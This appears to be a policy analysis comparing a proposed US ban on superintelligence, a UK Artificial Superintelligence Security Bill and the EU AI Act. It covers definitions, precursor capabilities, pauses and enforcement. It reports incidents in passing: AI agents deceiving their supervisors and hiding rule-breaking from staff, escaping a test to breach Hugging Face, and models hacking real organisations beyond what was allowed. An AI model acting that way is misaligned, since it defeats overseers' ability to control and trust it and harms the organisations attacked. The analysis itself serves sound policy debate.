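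Other definitions set a higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, uses the word for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The bill would cover an AI that still lost to the best people at a fifth of tasks, but the institute's definition would not. The bill's lower threshold would stop developers earlier and leave more room for error, but it would also make the ban more likely to cover useful products.

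The sponsors also changed the disempowerment test. Their early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. This is an improvement, because opponents of almost any political chatbot could argue that the chatbot undermines the government.

### Would the ban cover today's models?

If the comparison is with experts, today's frontier models probably do not outperform people in most domains, though they are extraordinarily good in some. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's Claude model, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could still make basic errors in multi-step projects and generate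 false information, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

If the bill's comparison is with an average adult, existing AI could easily count as superintelligence. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that AI can now do most of the cognitive work that once required a person, and that computers have long been far better at memory and calculation. AI still has gaps, but people's abilities are uneven too. A court that accepted this argument could find that companies were already selling superintelligence. The sponsors do not seem to intend this, and Tom's Guide notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Naming skilled professionals as the comparison in the bill would remove much of the doubt.

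Current systems seem further from meeting the disempowerment test. The International AI Safety Report concluded that they could not yet evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough to cause a loss of control on that scale. The report came out before the Hugging Face breach, so it may understate what newer agents can do. Even Noahpinion says that AI would need permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an automated supply chain for building more AI before it could take over.

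### Precursors

The restrictions on precursors would affect current models much sooner. Accounts differ on how strict they are. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", while Stan describes one of these characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These accounts are compatible if a company may keep a model after removing the forbidden ability, but removal is hard to prove. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge, and users often find ways around refusals.

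| Precursor | Evidence from current systems | Do they meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people | OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from staff | Very probably |
| Speeding up AI research | Models write code and run experiments for developers | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Changing their own functions | Models help build their successors, with human involvement | Depends on whether the change must be autonomous |
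| Helping to design weapons | Researchers have used AI to create new viruses | Depends on how much help counts |

The evidence is strongest for deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. Even without that incident, a test based on the capacity to deceive would be very easy to meet, because any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email can deceive a person. A workable rule would have to focus on models that deceive their own developers or users without being told to.

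Self-modification is harder to judge. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI building more advanced versions of itself without human input. No model does that yet, according to Outlook India, though Anthropic hands a growing share of its development work to AI agents. But the phrase "modify its own functions" could also describe a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions or builds itself a new tool, which agents routinely do.

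For weapons, the bill uses the term "uplift", which means how much more someone can achieve with the AI than without it. A chatbot that explains a textbook chapter on viruses gives little uplift, while one that guides an amateur through every laboratory step gives a great deal. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in a statement that AI-created viruses show that AI could help develop bioweapons. That is a reason for concern, but a virus that attacks only bacteria could also treat an infection. The department would need to set a threshold for uplift and decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off.

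The release also lists unauthorized cyberattacks as a capability to remove. Several companies' models have already carried out such attacks. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations from outside testing environments, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. The bill could therefore force changes to existing frontier models even if no system met its definition of superintelligence for years.

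### What would end the pause?

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law and apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, so it would still be allowed. Training a model with a trillion parameters on the same text would take about nine times the limit.

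Stan reports that the pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. According to the sponsors' release, the department would also need processes for reviewing models. Neither account gives a fixed date, so the pause could last months or many years. The Department of Homeland Security started work about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it mostly took over existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it was about to regulate.

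"Fully staffed" is a poor test for ending a pause, because government departments nearly always have vacancies. It also gives the president a lot of influence over the result, since a president could prolong the pause by leaving the department half empty, or end it by appointing a small staff, calling it full and approving weak rules. A clearer bill would list the rules and tests that must exist and require someone outside the administration to certify that they do.

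Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. Developers could presumably keep working on systems below the compute threshold, as long as those systems had no forbidden abilities. Many specialized models, such as those that read medical scans, should fall below the threshold because they usually take far less compute to train than a general-purpose chatbot. People could probably also keep using existing models, since the pause applies to development.

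It is less clear whether the act would prohibit research on existing frontier models. A safety team that wants to know why a model deceives people may need to train altered copies of it, which could count as developing an advanced system. The sponsors' release contains no exemption for safety research. Stopping this work during the pause would make little sense, because the department would need its results to write good rules. But a broad exemption would be easy to abuse, because better methods for controlling a model can also make it more capable and easier to sell.

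### Permission to build and release

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Banks likewise need a charter to take deposits. The department's rules would also require developers to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise the department.

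A company with a charter would first file a plan for its next model. It could not know exactly what the model would be able to do, so a useful plan would specify when to test it during training and which results would make the company stop. The department would monitor the system throughout development and inspect it before release. The company could not put the model on the market if the department had rejected it or had not finished reviewing it. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, a developer could release a model if the National Security Agency missed its deadline.

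Early involvement would address a weakness in the bills that focus on release. A regulator that had seen OpenAI's plan for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach might have asked how the company intended to keep the agents offline. But the department would need enough experts to supervise several laboratories at once. If it had too few, compulsory approval could become a second pause that Congress had not voted for.

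### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are losing control of the models they already have and should not build stronger ones. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. The office also quotes promises that Meta and OpenAI made last year to stop development if they could not make it safe, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. It claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

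The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names two supporters who work at AI companies: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for the company. Scholz considers an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

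Estimates like these are judgments, and experts disagree widely about them. The incidents are firmer evidence, but they most directly show that companies have been careless about containing their tests. Better containment rules might fix that. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that mistakes become impossible to correct once an AI is more capable than the people supervising it. If this is true, testing a superintelligence after building it is too late, and only a rule that applies before development can work. The sponsors do not prove this claim, but nobody has shown how to control such a system either. Congress could repeal a ban that turned out to be unnecessary, while a loss of control might be permanent.

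### Would it stop useful AI?

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. His group is also worried about superintelligence, so resistance to the bill doesn't come only from industry.

The main difficulty is that the same abilities can be useful or dangerous. An AI that understands how proteins interact could help design a cancer drug or a toxin. One that finds software flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them. Casar's reply that the bill leaves room for medical progress is convincing for specialized systems, but less so for a general-purpose model that makes discoveries because it is better than people at many kinds of science. Such a model is very close to what the bill bans.

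A permanent ban on superintelligence would unavoidably give up some benefits, such as cures for diseases if such a system could develop them safely. The Future of Life Institute's petition would allow superintelligence once scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress would have to change the law to allow it. Requiring Congress to reconsider the ban every few years would be a reasonable compromise, though companies would have an incentive to lobby hard before each vote.

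### China and the missing treaty

The most common objection is that China would keep developing superintelligence while American companies stopped. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead. Casar acknowledged that some opponents, including people in the technology industry, reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

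Some AI executives have taken a similar position. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. In February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cites both statements as support for slowing down, but they support the objection at least as much, because both men made international action a condition.

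The bill would require the AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. It would also make it US policy to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, using export controls and cooperation with allies. Sanders compared negotiating such agreements to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping during Xi's visit to Washington that week.

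The comparison supports a treaty more than a pause that one country starts alone. Under the treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union both destroyed missiles and sent inspectors to check on each other. The bill would stop American development on its first day, whether or not China had agreed to do the same. An AI treaty would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Steinhauser both want a deal with China. Khanna called for "basic inspections" and Steinhauser for a "verifiable" agreement.

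Congress can direct the executive branch to pursue a treaty, but it cannot make a president negotiate well or make China sign. Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence and told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so the treaty provision would probably achieve little while he is president.

The importance of the China objection depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If its builders could, a country that stopped might be dominated by one that did not, and an American pause would be very dangerous. If nobody could, winning the race would be as disastrous as losing it, and stopping even one of the leading competitors would allow more time. The sponsors think the second case is more likely. Their bill would be safer in the first case if the ban on superintelligence took effect immediately but the broader pause were short, renewable and tied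 to progress with China. The ban itself puts the United States at little competitive disadvantage while no one can build a superintelligence.

### Khanna's proposal and the data center moratorium

The Human Control Over AI Act that Khanna was reportedly planning would be narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill, because it would target only recursive self-improvement. A company could still build a model that surpassed people in medicine or law, as long as the model could not design more capable successors. This would leave more room for useful AI and avoid the problem of counting the domains in which a model surpasses people. It could also slow recursive self-improvement, which many researchers expect to lead to superintelligence.

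But Khanna would have to define "capable". Models already do a lot of AI research under human direction, so a broad definition would cover today's best systems. If the bill applied only to AI that could improve itself without human help, a company could have one engineer approve each step and then argue that the ban did not apply. A useful limit would probably have to measure how much of the research the AI does, and developers hold most of that information.

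Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, also announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, S. 4214, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March 2026. The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

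S. 4214 would be simpler to enforce because a construction site is much easier to identify than a superintelligence, but it would also be much less targeted. A company could go on training dangerous models in its existing data centers, while a hospital system might be unable to get computing power for harmless software. The moratorium would end only if a new law expressly ended it. Unless the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act did so, construction would not restart even if Congress passed the Act and the new department approved every model.

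## How would the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill work?

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent AI. It would also regulate computing power, certain dangerous AI capabilities, and AI that does AI research, all of which could lead to superintelligence. Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, it would not create a general pause on large training runs or a system of company charters.

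Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member outside the government make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The group had published its proposal by 7 September (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*).

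The fullest account of the rules is ControlAI's 42-clause draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version before Parliament may differ slightly. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes its definition of superintelligence with the word "capability", where the draft has "capabilities". Any revision would presumably also fix several wrong cross-references in the draft.

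The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on the whole bill, for 13 November. The bill does not appear to have advanced by early December. Other private members' bills have priority on the few Fridays when the Commons debates such bills, and a single MP's objection can stop a bill that the Commons has not had time to discuss.

### A definition based on power over the state

The UK draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Sanders-Casar bill instead mainly compares an AI with human beings.

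This avoids having to count the subjects in which an AI beats people. A system that outperformed every mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to these authorities, while one that was good only at cyberwarfare could be illegal. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) objects to both countries' bills because no technical, scientific or legal definition establishes when an AI has become superintelligent. The objection is weaker against the UK draft, which does not depend on measuring intelligence.

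But someone would still have to predict whether a system could defeat the police or the army, and nobody can safely test this in full. Evaluators would have to rely on smaller experiments, such as letting an AI attack a copy of a government network. They could easily disagree about how well the results predict what the system could do in a real crisis.

The definition might also cover AI that already exists. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a cyberattack took services at the UK's work and pensions ministry offline in late November, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it. A prosecutor could argue that an AI capable of such an attack can make part of the government ineffective. A short outage would probably not amount to serious damage to national security, but a longer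 attack on several ministries might.

The definition does not require the AI to act by itself, so a hacking tool under human direction could in principle qualify. Adding the word "independently" would exclude such tools, but it would also exclude an obedient AI that helped a small group overthrow the government, which is one of the outcomes a ban should prevent. It might be better to define more precisely how severe and lasting the damage must be.

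### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft sorts precursors into three groups. The home secretary, who runs the ministry for policing and domestic security, would have to specify certain precursors in regulations and could add others.

| Precursor | What the regulations must include | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from hardware built for AI | Providers monitor who uses it |
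| Skills | Cyberattack, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue them |

The home secretary would designate the most important providers of computing power. Each would keep a register of its customers, how much computing power they received, and what they planned to do with it, as far as the provider knew. It would also send the government regular figures on its capacity and largest users. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its equipment to commit an offense under the bill, much as banks must report suspected money laundering.

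These rules set no limit on computing power. A company could train a model using well over the 10^25 operations that would trigger the Sanders-Casar pause, as long as it followed the other rules. Monitoring would mainly help officials decide where to investigate. It would work less well for a British laboratory that rented servers in another country, because the duties cover only providers that make computing power available in the UK.

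The four skills count only if an AI can exercise them independently, meaning that people contribute too little to control the important steps. An AI that explains a software flaw to a hacker, who then plans the attack, does not have the cyberattack skill. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July clearly had that skill.

Some of the other skills are much broader. The financial skill covers an AI that can independently obtain enough money or revenue to buy services or infrastructure, so an agent that ran a profitable online shop and rented its own servers might qualify. The technology skill covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also "vehicles" that can cause physical harm. Read literally, that could include an AI that designs delivery vans. The manipulation skill is narrower. It covers persuading people to do things that cause serious harm, but not persuading them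 to express an opinion that human rights law protects.

Developers would have to take precautions to avoid materially improving these skills. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would see a meaningful increase in what the system can do. The regulations would have to require developers to filter their training data for content that teaches the skills and to avoid rewarding the use of those skills during training. Developers would also have to identify and manage harmless abilities that could make an AI better at a dangerous skill.

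The last requirement could be the hardest to meet. Programming is one of the main things customers pay AI companies for, and an AI that understands software better will usually be better at breaking into it. A strict rule could therefore hold back ordinary coding assistants. To limit this, the draft requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. The home secretary would also have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions were adequate and went no further than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months.

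Accelerants are scientific or technological goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft would ban intentional work toward any accelerant on the home secretary's list. The list must include automated AI research, because an AI that can design its successors might improve faster than people can check it.

The act would take effect three months after becoming law, but the draft sets no deadline for the regulations that specify the three groups. Until the home secretary issued those regulations, the specific rules on computing power, skills and automated research would not apply.

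### Intention, recklessness and the presumption of risk

The bill would make it an offense to intentionally do work designed to develop a superintelligence or to make its development easier. This would be the most serious offense, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It would also be an offense to do such work recklessly, or to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence.

The draft treats work designed to materially improve a dangerous skill, and work on an accelerant, as designed to help develop superintelligence. Without this rule, the intention offense would cover only people who set out to build superintelligence as the draft defines it. That would make the offense difficult to use, because few companies would admit to designing an AI that could defeat the armed forces, and most would describe the same project as a scientific assistant.

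This makes the rule on skills stricter than it first appears. Suppose a British security company trains an AI to break into networks so that customers can find and fix weaknesses in their own. Because the company is deliberately improving the AI's skill at cyberattacks, it could commit the intention offense even if it takes every required precaution. The draft expressly rules out the defenses that the work was meant to be beneficial or that the company followed a voluntary safety code.

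The government could face the same problem, because the ban would bind it too. The AI minister, Narayan, announced in October that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its cyber defenses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It could probably use an existing model for this lawfully, but the ban would apparently prohibit training one to be better at finding and exploiting security flaws. A safety researcher who trained a model to hack in order to measure how dangerous it could become might also break the law, since the draft has no general exemption for safety research.

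Recklessness has two parts. There must be a substantial risk that the work could lead to a superintelligence or make one easier to develop. The developer must also have failed to consider the risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have done so. The court would presume that there was a substantial risk if the work was connected with a material improvement in a dangerous skill.

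Suppose a laboratory trains a general coding assistant. In tests before training, the model breaks into 5 of 50 simulated networks without help, and afterward it breaks into 20. An expert would very probably call this a meaningful increase, so the court would presume a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to prove the second part, for example by showing that managers ignored the test results and kept training.

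If the laboratory had skipped a required precaution, such as filtering hacking guides out of the training data, the prosecution could establish recklessness from that failure alone, provided it was materially connected with the risk and no evidence pointed the other way. The court could also consider any extra precautions the laboratory took, but not those meant only to manage a superintelligence once it existed. A laboratory that spent heavily on a secure sandbox might get little credit, because the draft's purpose is to prevent the system from existing.

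Some presumption is reasonable because a prosecutor can hardly prove what an unbuilt system would have been able to do, and developers have most of the evidence. But the draft ties the presumption to improvement instead of a dangerous level of ability. A weak model that goes from breaking into one test network to six could trigger it as easily as a model that was already close to defeating every network. Since new frontier models are usually better at hacking than earlier ones, the presumption could apply to almost every major release. Limiting it to models above a tested level of skill would target the most dangerous work more precisely.

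### Would AI-led research be a crime?

The ban on automated AI research depends on whether the AI acts with "material autonomy". An AI acts with material autonomy if it sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage.

To see how the bill would apply, suppose a laboratory in Manchester worked exactly as Anthropic does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

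An AI that leads a project almost certainly influences its methods, so it would meet the first part of the test. Whether it meets the second part depends on what "supervision" means. The AI might propose an experiment, wait for a researcher to approve it, design the training run and wait again. The researcher approves each important stage in advance, so the AI does not have material autonomy, even though it came up with all the ideas.

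In another project, a researcher might ask the AI on Friday to make a model better at chemistry. Over the weekend the AI chooses the methods, runs 40 experiments, drops the failures and builds on the successes. The AI probably does have material autonomy here, because a person approved the goal in advance but not the later designs and methods. Reviewing the results on Monday would not change this.

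The AI must also do the research "to a substantial extent", but the draft does not explain how to measure this. If a fifth of the Manchester laboratory's AI-led work resembled the weekend project, such work would make up about 5% of all the laboratory's research. A court might consider that too little if it looked at the whole laboratory, but could find that the AI had done nearly all of the research if it looked at one project at a time.

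The laboratory would therefore probably not commit this offense if people approved every important stage in advance, but probably would if they regularly checked the work only afterward. The 26% figure is not enough to determine whether the laboratory would commit the offense. Even a laboratory where AI led no research could commit it, because the ban covers work toward the *goal* of autonomous AI research. Building software that would let an AI run its own experiments next year could be enough.

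The test also has a loophole. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for dangerous skills, but does not do so for automated research. One employee who approved 200 AI-written plans a day without reading them might keep a company within the law. Representative Khanna's narrower American proposal could have the same weakness. Parliament could fix it by requiring the person who approves a plan to understand it and have enough time to reject it.

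### Work outside the United Kingdom

The ban would cover work only if a substantial part of its technical, computing, operational or organizational steps takes place in the UK, whether or not the company is British. It would not cover most of Anthropic's research, because the company is based in San Francisco.

| Example | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| An American company does all its work in the United States | No |
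| A London team designs a model and trains it on American servers | Probably, if the London work is a substantial part |
| Managers in California direct a training project in Manchester | Yes |
| A British investor funds a laboratory that works entirely abroad | Probably not |
| Someone in Leeds knowingly runs a copy of a foreign superintelligence | Yes |
| A British customer uses a superintelligence on foreign servers | Unclear, because the draft does not define "operating" |

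The second example matters most in practice because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If its British researchers designed a prohibited system, running the calculations in an Iowa data center would not necessarily avoid the ban. The company could try moving the researchers as well. The UK would then lose jobs and expertise, and the system might still be built.

The majority of the most advanced models come from companies with headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The bill could stop someone from building a superintelligence in Britain, but it could not protect Britain from one built in another country.

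The draft partly addresses foreign systems through emergency planning. Within six months of the act becoming law, the home secretary would have to prepare plans for the possibility that someone anywhere in the world was close to building a superintelligence. The plans would cover the armed forces, the intelligence services, the police and essential infrastructure, and officials would have to test them in an exercise every six months. The planning could be useful even if the criminal ban achieved little, because a dangerous AI could attack British computers from abroad.

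### The duty to seek a global ban

The draft addresses foreign development mainly through a treaty. The home secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement that bans superintelligence worldwide and restricts its precursors. The agreement should include inspections to check compliance and measures to persuade more countries to join.

The draft would also require the UK to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least once every six months and to work with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The home secretary would have to report to Parliament every year on the risks and the progress of negotiations, and set out the government's negotiating aims in the first report.

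This is only a duty to try, so a minister who held the meetings and wrote the reports would probably comply even if no other country showed interest. Parliament would at least have regular evidence of how hard the government was trying.

The domestic ban would apply even without a treaty. As with the American bill, critics object that rivals would carry on. Raus sees little chance that China would follow an international ban. But the UK has a much smaller share of frontier development than the United States, so it has less to lose by acting alone, though its ban would also slow the race less. The strongest argument for acting first is that a British government could more credibly ask other countries to prohibit superintelligence if it had already done so itself.

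Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons. He wants the government to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to begin negotiations in 2027. More than 70 MPs and peers supported this plan and the bill in a letter to Burnham on 11 September. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Sobel is also one of over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's more general call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

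### Why the government opposes the bill

Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than a year later, the new government had not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) attributes the delay to competing priorities.

Ministers have avoided committing to a date for an AI bill. In December 2025, Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When a member asked for a timetable in January 2026, Narayan replied that the government did not speculate about future legislation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July, the government was telling the House of Lords that it preferred rules for particular sectors and would legislate where it saw a need,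 according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that month, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no movement toward a general AI bill under the new government.

The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower action on national security risks. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that three days later, in response to a proposed emergency shutdown power, a government spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That argument also applies to Sobel's bill.

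*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan later claimed at the Labour Party conference that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

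Neither reason amounts to a ban. Breese reports that John Buyers, an AI lawyer at the firm CMS, told the news site Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that copies material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owner but is unlikely to commit a crime. UK copyright law also has limited reach over training done abroad. The photo agency Getty Images sued the image-generator company Stability AI, but dropped its claim over training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

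The shortage of data centers is an obstacle today, but the government is trying to remove it. Ministers told the Lords in July that they were investing in infrastructure and "AI growth zones". If these investments succeed, the UK will become a more practical place to train frontier models, and Narayan's argument will weaken.

The government has a stronger argument about effectiveness. A ban that applies to few leading developers would do little by itself to stop superintelligence, and the draft's broad rules on skills could burden useful British companies. These are good reasons to narrow the bill or concentrate on a treaty, but they do not explain why the UK has no binding rules for frontier developers.

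### The narrower measures

In his statement of 12 October, Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, in addition to the use of frontier AI in government cyber defense. He also announced a review of how the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

That bill would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centers and companies that manage other organizations' IT. These organizations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should cover public services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These measures should make attacks less damaging, but unlike the American state laws, which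 regulate the companies that build the models, the bill mainly regulates the potential victims.

The AI Security Institute, the main British body that examines frontier models, has more than 100 technical specialists but no power to demand access to the models. The committee pointed out in its November report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn about an incident. If a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe, the company can go ahead.

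The committee listed ten gaps in UK law, including no compulsory incident reporting, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no rules for models that companies use only internally. It recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted laws and an international convention. Seven of its eleven members belong to Labour, so the pressure for legislation comes partly from the governing party.

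Burnham has adopted some of the same principles, but for an international agreement. He told MPs on 30 November that AI able to improve itself without human direction could be a dangerous tipping point. He was responding partly to a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes an exchange in which Burnham quoted the letter.

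The prime minister wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would call for human control of AI, openness about risks, prompt incident reports, independent checks on developers, and beneficial uses in fields such as science and medicine. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government's budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of public services.

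Burnham's concern about self-improving AI closely matches the reason for Sobel's ban on automated research. But Burnham did not announce a British law to restrict such research, or to require the reports and independent checks he wants other countries to support. Narayan (2026) had left that possibility open in September, writing to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

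Parliament has also considered a much broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, first introduced in November 2023 (Brown, 2023, *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*). It would create an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators, and would require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. A bank that used AI to assess loans would have duties under Holmes's bill, but not under Sobel's unless it also did something much more dangerous.

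Holmes argues that well-designed rules help innovation by giving companies clarity, according to Westminster Brief. He reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. Parallel Parliament (2026) shows that he was still asking ministers to assess the case for a general AI law in June 2026. A law like California's would fall between his bill and Sobel's because it would impose safety duties on frontier developers but no ban. The committee's recommendations are closest to that approach. The government would normally reply to them within two months, by mid-January 2027.

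## How does the EU AI Act, which binds France, Germany and Italy, differ in scope?

France, Germany and Italy already have binding rules for frontier developers under the EU AI Act, while the UK does not. But most of the Act concerns ordinary products, such as hiring software, that the American and British frontier bills do not cover.

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, with the heaviest duties on the most capable ones. A model is the trained core, such as the one behind ChatGPT. A system is the product a company builds around a model, with an interface and often other software tools. A company that sells either in the EU must comply wherever it is headquartered, under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

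### Sorting AI by use

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers: prohibited practices, high risk, transparency risk and minimal risk (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*).

| Tier | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Reading job applicants' emotions from their faces | Nobody may sell or use AI for this |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants | The provider must meet detailed requirements before selling the system |
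| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No special duties |

*Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the prohibited uses as manipulative, exploitative or meant for social control or surveillance. The technology can stay legal for other uses. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether an applicant is nervous, but a trucking company may use very similar software to detect that a driver is falling asleep.

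Rules for high-risk systems make up the largest part of the Act. Providers of these systems must check the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and carry out a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements). Levy and Perl cite the criticism that providers largely certify themselves, and add that the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, but a vendor of hiring software has no comparable limit on how often its product may wrongly reject someone.

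The European Commission's *Employment* page shows that the Act's treatment of an AI system depends on its use. Suppose a software company builds three products with the same small language model, which reads CVs. A product that ranks applicants for recruiters is high-risk, even if the recruiters can override the ranking. One that only organizes the CVs in a searchable database is exempt, because it performs a narrow task with no real effect on who gets hired. One that helps applicants tailor their own CVs to a job isn't a recruitment system.

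Under the Commission's draft guidelines, vendors generally cannot avoid the high-risk tier just by keeping a person in charge of the final decision, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

### Duties for general-purpose models

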